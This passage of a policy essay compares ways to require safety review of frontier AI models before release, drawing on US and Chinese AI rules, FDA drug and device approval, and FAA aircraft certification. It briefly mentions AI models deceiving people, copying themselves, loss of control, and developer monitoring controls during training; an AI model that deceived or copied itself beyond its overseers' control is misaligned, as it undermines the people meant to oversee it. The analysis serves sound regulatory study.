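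Cato also wants Congress to pass a law, but it opposes FDA-style approval because it expects industry and politicians to capture the regulator.

The episode also shows that the process can be fast. Within 21 days of Fable 5's release, Amazon found a weakness, Anthropic built a mitigation, CAISI tested it, and the government allowed the model back on sale. But the process began only after the public had the model, and it worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. The government also set no standard for other developers, even though Anthropic had found that their models could do the same thing.

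### A framework that stayed private

Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" it could use if they didn't follow the process in the June executive order. The review is still voluntary, but a developer that skips it has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

On August 4, the White House discussed its finished but unpublished framework for these reviews with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

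The framework excludes open-weight models. This spares small developers a review, but no later order could recall these models once their weights are public. Some developers still dislike the exclusion because customers may prefer models that seem to have the government's approval, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

Companies would submit a version close to launch, and officials from several agencies would review it. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. If "employee" means the developer's own staff, the framework would restrict some internal use, which most American proposals barely address.

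In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the secrecy "baffling". On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups from across the political spectrum asked Trump to publish the framework, including its standards and how it works, though they accepted that he might have to withhold some parts for security. The administration still hadn't published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system.

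### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection that each company should have:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
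- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. A company could satisfy all four points without showing a model to the government.

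The companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with officials on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

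The accord's main advantage over a test just before release is that its controls apply during training, when better monitoring could have caught several of the 2026 break-ins. Its main weakness is that a company can decide its own controls are good enough.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk.

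A developer that published an honest report of a serious danger could still release the model immediately afterward. The law would give California grounds to object only if the release broke the developer's own plan, in which case the state could fine the developer.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, no longer includes the ban but will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

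Illinois adds independent audits. An auditor can find broken promises that a reader of the company's own reports might miss. But developers don't need permission from the auditor or the state to release a model.

### China's assessment and filing system

China regulated generative AI quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other agencies in July, and they took effect on August 15. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public two weeks later.

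China's rules require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much computation was used in training. In practice, this includes nearly every public chatbot. The requirements apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so companies that use a model only internally are exempt, and the rules don't clearly apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

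A developer files with the provincial office of the CAC. The file includes:

- a report on the developer's own security assessment
- the terms of service
- the rules its staff used to label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- the questions it used to test the model

Provincial officials examine the file and try out the service, and then the national office reviews it. Although the rules call this a filing, it works much like approval regulation, because a company can't safely launch until officials accept the file.

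A Chinese technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. The developer must check 4,000 random pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. The developer also needs at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. A national standard with much the same structure replaced the document in November 2025.

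American regulators could usefully copy the test for needless refusals, which discourages developers from passing by blocking everything. But these pass marks are too low for rare, catastrophic dangers. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions has about a 64% chance of answering at least one in 20 independent attempts. That may be acceptable to a censor, but one complete answer about a biological weapon could be enough to cause a disaster.

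The 2024 document told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these abilities.

The process usually takes several months, partly because officials ask for corrections. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed it, up from 302 a year earlier, according to the CAC. Another 435 apps had used a simpler registration for companies building on a model that has already passed. China has shown that a government can check hundreds of AI services a year before launch, but its tests are much shallower than the hacking or biology tests a frontier model needs.

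### Which steps each system contains

| System | Finds the risk | Develops and tests mitigations | Requires them before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements and the federal framework | Yes, for models that developers submit | Partly; testers can suggest fixes and try them | No |
| Export order of June 2026 | Yes, but after release | Yes; Anthropic built a classifier and CAISI tested it | Only for one company's return to the market |
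| September accord | Left to companies and their auditors | Left to companies and their auditors | No |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Developers assess and disclose risks | Developers choose their own | No; they must publish their plans and follow them |
| Illinois | Developers assess risks, with outside audits | Developers choose their own | No |
| China's filing system | Yes, mostly for harmful or forbidden content | Yes, mainly filters and refusals | Yes, for services open to the public in mainland China |

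## How drugs and medical devices are approved

American drug regulation includes all three steps. Trials reveal a drug's risks, the manufacturer limits them by changing the dose, the warnings or the permitted patients, and nobody may sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Kevin Hassett, who runs the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering requiring that advanced AI models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played down the remark. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* quotes Hassett and argues that such a requirement would be a disaster.

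### From 60 days of silence to a required yes

In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep infections, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, according to *Certified Safe*. The medicine killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered 234 gallons. The company had released 240 gallons, according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, so the deaths were caused by the roughly six gallons that weren't recovered.

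Until 1938, the FDA could generally act against a drug only after it was on sale. That year, Congress began requiring manufacturers to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the manufacturer could sell the drug. Some AI bills would revive this kind of automatic clearance. The FDA had received 13,000 applications under the law by 1962, according to *Part III* of its official history.

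In September 1960, the FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the FDA's 60-day deadline each time, until doctors in Europe traced thousands of severe birth defects to the drug. If she had been too busy to reply by the deadline, the company could have started selling it.

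A company gave thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and 17 babies harmed by the drug were born in the United States, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Congress changed the law in 1962. Since then, a manufacturer has had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works and get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The law also gave the FDA 180 days to decide and more control over trials, and required it to check whether drugs approved since 1938 were effective. By 1984 the agency had reviewed 3,443 of these older products and found 1,051 ineffective. An AI law could similarly require tests of models that are already on sale.

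### A drug's path to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people. If the agency doesn't object within 30 days, the trials can begin. The danger is limited because the first trial involves few people and doctors can stop it. The company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

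The trials have three phases. The table shows typical numbers of volunteers, taken from *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?*, and success rates from 2014 to 2023, taken from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses a commercial database.

| Stage | Main purpose | Volunteers | Share that succeeds | Left from 1,000 drugs |
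|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety, usually in healthy people | Up to 100 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | See whether the drug helps patients | 100 to 500 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | Measure benefits and risks in larger, more varied groups | Usually thousands | 55% | 72 |
| FDA review | Decide whether to allow sales | None | 92% | 67 |

An overall success rate of 6.7% is lower than the 10% that earlier studies usually found. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* that calculations based on success from one phase to the next can be biased. The failures also include drugs that companies dropped because a competitor had something better. But on any of these figures, the FDA stops very few drugs by refusing them at the end. Most of its influence comes from the trials it requires, which give companies a reason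 to abandon bad drugs themselves.

The review itself is fairly quick. The FDA aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for *priority* drugs that would significantly improve treatment. These periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the targets are 12 and eight months from submission. Those were also the median approval times in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. Of the 69 new drugs from the previous year's applications that were due for a decision, the agency met its deadline for 65. A drug stays off the market until it is approved, even if the FDA misses the deadline.

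Fees from manufacturers, now more than $4 million for a typical full application, pay for much of the FDA's drug review work. Congress introduced them in 1992 because reviews were slow. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to the GAO. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* reports that the FDA approved 46 new drugs that year. An American AI regulator might receive about as many frontier model versions in a year, but the FDA has thousands of staff to review medicines.

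The trials take far longer than the review. The median new drug in 2025 had spent ten years in clinical development, up from 8.9 years in 2024, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months, an IQVIA executive wrote in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), and companies lost more time between trials.

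Out of Control contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model stays current. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a hacking test doesn't have to wait for patients to enrol or for a disease to progress. But the FDA's review times alone would be too slow for AI. Even a six-month priority review would take more than twice as long as the ten-week gaps between Anthropic's releases in 2026.

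Drug development is also expensive. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimated a median cost of $708 million for 38 drugs approved in 2019. The mean was $1.31 billion because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. The direct cost of a typical drug was $150 million. Including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raised this to $193 million, and including the cost of failed drugs raised it to $708 million. These estimates include trials that companies ran for reasons other than meeting FDA requirements, such as marketing, so those requirements account for only part of the cost.

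After a drug is approved, its manufacturer must still report side effects and admit inspectors, and the FDA can demand more trials, change the warnings or take the drug off the market. The extra trials often don't happen on time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run such trials (31%). An AI regulator that lets a company release a model first and finish the tests later should therefore make the permission expire if the results don't arrive on time.

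### Shortcuts and their price

*Accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS crisis, lets a company seek approval based on a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign that probably predicts a real benefit. For example, a trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer. Patients get the drug years earlier, and the company has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

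Surrogate measures often fail to predict whether a drug will benefit patients. In a 2024 study in JAMA, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still pending. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 43% of the uses. The FDA had converted some of the others based on another surrogate measure.

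Withdrawing a drug can be slow even after it clearly fails a trial. In 2011, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023 because the manufacturer contested its removal. Congress has since allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval, and has simplified withdrawal.

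Most tests of AI models also measure surrogates. A high score on a biology exam is supposed to predict that a model will help someone make a virus, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues, models that outperformed experts on written tests gave novices no clear advantage overall. Drug regulators have spent decades learning which surrogates to trust. AI regulators have barely started, so they should treat decisions based on benchmarks as provisional until they know more.

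*Breakthrough status*, which dates from 2012, is for drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement on existing treatments. The company gets frequent advice from senior FDA staff while it designs its trials. Officially, the standard of proof doesn't change. But the advice takes staff time away from other drugs, and it may make officials less detached when they later judge trials they helped to plan.

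*Emergency use authorization* lowers the standard. In a declared emergency, the FDA can allow a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and there is no adequate approved alternative. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for their COVID-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020, and the FDA authorized it 21 days later. The companies already had results from a trial of about 44,000 people, so the FDA gave up only months of follow-up data. Earlier that year, it had authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on much weaker evidence, then revoked the authorization after 11 weeks.

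An agency can also be too strict and then too lax within a few weeks, as the FDA was during the pandemic. *Out of Control* rightly criticises FDA procedures for delaying early COVID-19 tests. In March 2020 the agency let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation, but so many were inaccurate that it tightened the rules again in May.

### Devices that resemble older devices

Medical devices are a closer match for AI than drugs are, because manufacturers keep changing them and many contain software. Since 1976 the FDA has sorted them by risk. The riskiest devices, such as new heart valves, usually need full approval based on clinical evidence. Most medium-risk devices go through a much easier procedure called *510(k) clearance*, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This often requires no new trial on people. The FDA aims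 to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer, and clears about 3,000 devices a year.

The weakness of comparing each new device with an earlier one is that small differences accumulate. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, got clearance for a metal hip joint without a clinical trial. It recalled the joint in 2010, after about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the joint's ancestry through a chain of 95 devices going back more than five decades. An AI regulator that compared each model only with its predecessor would make the same mistake. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, concluded that 510(k) clearance was not designed to establish safety and recommended replacing it, but Congress has kept it.

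Most of the more than 1,000 AI devices that the FDA has authorised, such as programs that look for strokes in brain scans, also used this procedure. They raised a new problem. A manufacturer may want to retrain its program on new scans every few months, and a fresh review each time would discourage improvements. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed *predetermined change control plans*, in which the FDA approves future changes in advance. A plan has three parts:

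- a description of each planned change
- the method for making and testing it, including the result it must achieve
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will control them

Suppose a stroke program finds 92% of strokes. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as the new version finds at least 92% in a fixed set of scans not used for training. The manufacturer can then install the update without asking the FDA again. To make the program look for tumours as well, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA.

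Agreeing on changes in advance would suit the safeguards around a frontier model well. The regulator could let a developer adjust a classifier to block fewer harmless requests, provided the new version still stops the same share of a secret set of attacks held by the regulator. Such a plan could cover changes like Anthropic's reduction in needless blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. It wouldn't work for a new generation of models, because the developer can't list their new abilities beforehand.

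### Utah's prescribing pilot

A regulator can also start with close supervision and relax it as evidence arrives. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The state approved the pilot, and the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

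| Patients | Human check |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | A doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | A doctor reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | A doctor checks a weekly sample |

By the same arithmetic as for clean AI tests, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3% after 100 patients without one, and about 0.6% after 500. That is a sensible basis for relaxing the checks on acne creams, but 500 good results would be very weak evidence for ruling out a mistake that could kill thousands of people. A regulator that copied the design should also set an error rate at which the stricter checks return.

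Staged release of a hosted frontier model could work in the same way, with more users and more powerful tools at each stage.

### What delay has cost

The best-known example of harm from delay concerns beta-blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. Out of Control says that the FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe did, and took about another decade to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. It says experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, but it cites no study.

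Beta-blockers save lives after a heart attack. In an American trial of 3,837 survivors, 7.2% of those given the beta-blocker propranolol died over about two years, compared with 9.8% of those given a placebo. But that result and a similar Norwegian one were not available until 1981, and the FDA approved a beta-blocker for such patients the same year. Any estimate of the deaths caused by the delay in the 1970s has to assume that doctors would have prescribed the drugs widely before they had this evidence. American doctors could also legally prescribe propranolol for unapproved uses from 1968. Practolol, a beta-blocker that critics of the FDA had wanted sooner, turned out to damage patients' eyes and abdomens. The delay probably caused deaths, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

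Broader estimates are also weak. Gieringer, in the Cato Journal in 1985, estimated that FDA delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while its caution saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. The nearly sixfold range in the estimate of deaths shows how much it depends on the assumptions. Philipson and colleagues (2008) had a better starting point because they studied the effects of shorter reviews after fees were introduced in 1992. They concluded that faster access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety caused the loss of at most 56,000. However, they got the first figure by converting economic gains into years of life, not by counting patients who lived longer.

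Deadlines may also make approvals less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadline had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2017 study of 222 drugs and biological medicines approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third of the 222 received a serious new safety warning or were withdrawn after approval. Neither study proves that haste caused the problems, since difficult applications may both take longer to review and involve more undetected risks.

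### What caution has saved

The evidence on thalidomide is much firmer. Nobody doubts that it caused the birth defects, and we can estimate from other countries what would have happened if Kelsey had approved it. West Germany, where it was widely available, had several thousand affected births. At the same rate, the United States, with about three times as many people, would probably have had more than 10,000. The delay also did patients very little harm, because other sedatives were available. But this is one case, chosen because it was so dramatic, and we can't judge from it whether the FDA's average decision is too cautious.

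The approval process also misses some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The risk was hard to notice in individual patients because heart attacks are common anyway. If an AI model made ordinary cyberattacks somewhat more frequent, the increase would be hard to notice for the same reason.

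So both kinds of error can be enormous, and the drug evidence gives no ratio between them that a regulator could transfer to AI.

### Whether the method fits frontier models

Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes approval regulation work for drugs and whether frontier AI has the same features. They don't argue for or against approval regulation in general. They conclude that the conditions it needs may not exist yet for frontier AI but could develop. Evidence since 2024 has weakened some of their objections and strengthened others.

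One objection to approving AI models as the FDA approves drugs is that a model is harder to define as a product. The FDA can pool results from thousands of patients because a drug's molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy. A model changes whenever someone retrains it or connects it to new tools, so results for one version may not apply to the next. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in 2026, have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and a regulator that approved the weights would have approved both. The regulator would instead have to approve a particular combination of model, safeguards and tools, which is possible only while the developer controls all three.

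Uncertainty is a deeper difficulty. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver and how to measure the damage, but AI regulators may be unable to give a known danger a probability, or may fail to imagine a danger at all. Carpenter and Ezell give an example from before the 2008 financial crisis, when a federal regulator's *stress tests* of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

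This objection is now much weaker for cyberattacks because testers can measure whether a model breaks into a system. For biology, Hong and colleagues showed that researchers can run a randomised trial of an AI model much as they would of a drug, but their trial was too small. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 6% to 12%. Such a trial would be larger than a typical phase II drug trial but smaller than most phase III trials.

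For loss of control, the objection is stronger than it was in 2024. Anthropic's checks for reckless behaviour depended more heavily on somebody thinking of the right question than any drug test does.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that AI risks can spread. A patient who takes a drug bears most of the risk and has usually agreed to it, but a model can harm people who have never used it. Someone can also steal a failed model, whereas a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. The Hugging Face break-in makes this argument much stronger because it happened during an internal test.

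The FDA protected most Americans from thalidomide even though other countries sold it. It could not have done so if anyone abroad had been able to send unlimited copies of the drug over the internet, as they could with an AI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider international agreement far more important for AI than for medicines. They find it encouraging that Europe, which used to have looser drug rules than the United States, moved towards the stricter American system rather than causing the United States to lower its standards.

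Their last major concern is whether a regulator can see what companies do. Drug companies test their products in hospitals, where doctors and outside scientists can observe the tests, and insurers are reluctant to pay for unapproved medicines. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone else knowing. Banks can also hide what they do, but the United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts shows that close inspection of an AI developer is practical, though Anthropic could have refused access.

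The small number of frontier developers makes inspection easier. It also gives them a reason to behave well, because each one will soon need permission for another model. Carpenter and Ezell describe the same incentive among drug companies, which depend on a stream of new products and don't want the FDA to distrust them.

*Out of Control* objects that approval favours large companies, and drug figures partly support this. Mulcahy and colleagues found that companies outside the top 20 spent about 38% more on research for each month that a patient spent in a trial than the top 20 did. Small AI developers would probably face a similar disadvantage, so a quick screening test that exempts harmless models would help them more than a discount on the fee for a full review.

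Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules for AI before trying full approval, as happened with medicines, but they admit that a catastrophe could come first. American drug law took from 1906 to 1962 to move from removing bad medicines from the market to approving medicines before sale. When a poisonous medicine was sold in 1937, during that period, inspectors could still collect nearly all of it by hand.

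## How aircraft, driverless cars and new chemicals are approved

The FDA judges every new drug against the same broad standard, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has detailed engineering rules. Aircraft designers keep inventing things that those rules don't cover. The FAA can then write a rule for that one design, which the manufacturer has to meet before the aircraft can carry passengers. This is one of the closest established parallels to finding a danger in a new AI model, working out a mitigation and requiring it before release.

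### Agreeing on the rules for one aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer needs a *type certificate*, the FAA's approval of a design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer briefs officials on the aircraft and submits an application. The two sides agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer proposes a test, analysis, inspection or simulation to show that the design meets each one. The FAA agrees in advance what will count as a pass, then inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests. A manufacturer whose design passes still needs a production certificate, which it gets by showing that it can build every copy to the approved design. *Certified Safe* adapts much of this sequence for AI models.

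Certifying a new aircraft can take most of a decade, although the manufacturer spends much of that time designing and building it. Boeing applied for the 787's type certificate in March 2003 and received it in August 2011.

If a defect appears later, the FAA can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect or repair a type of aircraft or to change how crews fly it. The FAA can do this even when the defect has caused little harm. Its *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2026) required a change to the flight manual after someone reported that two main electrical circuits on a Falcon 2000EX business jet had failed at the same time during an approach.

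### A rule for one battery

In September 2004, Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The FAA's battery rules covered older types, which don't contain flammable liquid. Makers of phones and electric cars had already found that lithium-ion cells could overheat, leak and catch fire. The FAA therefore wrote *special conditions*, which are rules for a new design feature that the general rules don't adequately cover. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) contains nine requirements for the 787's batteries, including limits on toxic gas and a system to prevent overcharging.

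| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2004 | Boeing tells the FAA about the batteries |
| November 2006 | The battery's manufacturer drives a nail through one cell; smoke escapes, but the damage doesn't spread to other cells |
| January 2007 | The FAA approves Boeing's test plan |
| April 30, 2007 | The FAA publishes the proposed special conditions |
| October 11, 2007 | The FAA publishes the final version, which takes effect in November |
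| January 7 and 16, 2013 | Batteries on two 787s overheat, and the FAA grounds the American fleet |
| April 2013 | The FAA orders airlines to install a modified battery before the aircraft fly again |

The FAA took less than six months to go from the proposal to the final rule, a stage that has taken OSHA 39 months on average. The FAA was faster partly because its rule affected one company and only the pilots' union commented. The union cited FAA research showing that a small fire could make a cell release flammable liquid. The FAA left the rule unchanged, replying that its conditions were intended to prevent fires.

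The conditions were good. One required a design that would prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", which occurred in 2013, but nobody had properly tested whether the battery met this condition. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, Boeing and the FAA had believed that only overcharging could cause such an increase, so they left out a test of the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell.

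Boeing had concluded from the nail test that one bad cell wouldn't damage the others. But the battery maker had tested an early version, at an ordinary temperature and without the electrical connections of a real aircraft. When the NTSB drove a nail through a cell at the battery's maximum operating temperature in 2014, the failure spread to every cell.

Boeing had calculated that a cell would vent gas or liquid about once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB noted in its report on the January 7 fire that the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when it had its second failure. That was nearly 400 times the predicted rate. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

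The repair took about three months. Boeing put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, and changed the battery's interior to stop a failure from spreading. More than a year later, investigators still hadn't established what caused the short circuit. The FAA had accepted a mitigation that would contain a failure it couldn't fully explain, and an AI regulator would often have to do the same.

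The timeline also shows that the FAA approved the test plan three months before it showed the public the requirements, a mistake that an AI regulator could easily avoid. If the FAA had published the two together, the pilots' union could have asked why nobody planned to test for a short circuit inside a cell. A regulator that writes a special condition for an AI model should publish the test with it, leaving out only what would help an attacker. It should also say how it will reproduce the worst conditions the model is likely to face.

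The comparison with aircraft is limited because AI developers may learn about a new feature much later than aircraft makers do. Boeing chose its battery and could tell the FAA about it three years before the rule was final. An AI developer may discover a dangerous skill only after training, when the model is nearly ready to sell. Even the FAA's five and a half months would then be longer than two of the gaps between Anthropic's releases in 2026. AI regulators would therefore need to prepare conditions for likely skills in advance, with much less idea than aircraft engineers have of what to prepare for.

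### Temporary rules that last for decades

Special conditions work quickly because they bind only one manufacturer, but the FAA then has to repeat them for the next one. The 787 was also the first airliner for which the FAA wrote special conditions on hacking. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) explains that the agency has written them for every new airliner since, starting in 2009. Each time, manufacturers have had to do much the same things: keep intruders out of the aircraft's systems, prevent harmful changes to them, and maintain those protections in service.

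A working group of government and industry experts recommended a general cybersecurity rule for aircraft in 2016. The European regulator adopted one in 2020, but the FAA didn't propose its own until August 2024. In that proposal, the FAA acknowledged that repeated special conditions can differ from project to project, which adds time and expense for both sides. In June 2026 it was still writing a special condition for a single modification to a Falcon 900EX, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026).

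To reduce the number of special conditions it needs, the FAA proposed on June 26, 2026 to write frequently used ones into its general rules, as AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (2026) reported. New designs will still require others. For example, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) proposed conditions for an electric aircraft engine in March 2024 because the agency's engine standards didn't adequately cover propulsion by electric motor.

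An AI law could prevent this drift by making each condition on a single model expire after two years unless the regulator had proposed a rule for all similar models by then. The regulator would have to decide whether the condition had been useful, and competitors would know how long the rules could differ between similar models.

### The 737 MAX and the cost of delegation

Nobody died in the 787 fires, but two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, 189 off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and 157 in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it.

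The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so Congress lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees belonged to a unit that the company managed. They had to judge their colleagues' work against the FAA's rules, knowing that failing it could delay the aircraft. In a 2016 company survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure.

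Boeing also failed to keep the FAA informed. It first said MCAS would move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. After test flights, it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Neither key FAA engineers nor the officials who decided what training pilots needed learned of the change. The flight manual that airlines received didn't explain MCAS. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

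The FAA's response to the Indonesian crash was fast but too weak. Nine days after the crash, it issued an emergency airworthiness directive on how pilots should respond if the nose kept moving down. The next month, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the Ethiopian crash happened before the fix was ready. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after China and the European Union had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

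*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Delegating tests to a company can have a similar effect, even without bribes or promises of jobs. The company's engineers gain experience by doing the tests, while the regulator's engineers gradually lose the knowledge they would need to disagree. An AI regulator would have this problem from the start, since most of the experts already work for developers.

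Congress changed the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.
- Managers who pressure or interfere with those employees can face civil penalties.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain safety findings.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and keep it up to date.

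Putting the law into practice has been slow. The FAA didn't propose detailed regulations on disclosure until January 2024, more than three years after the law passed, in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). The next month, an expert panel that Congress had created reported that Boeing's reorganised unit left less room for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoffs.

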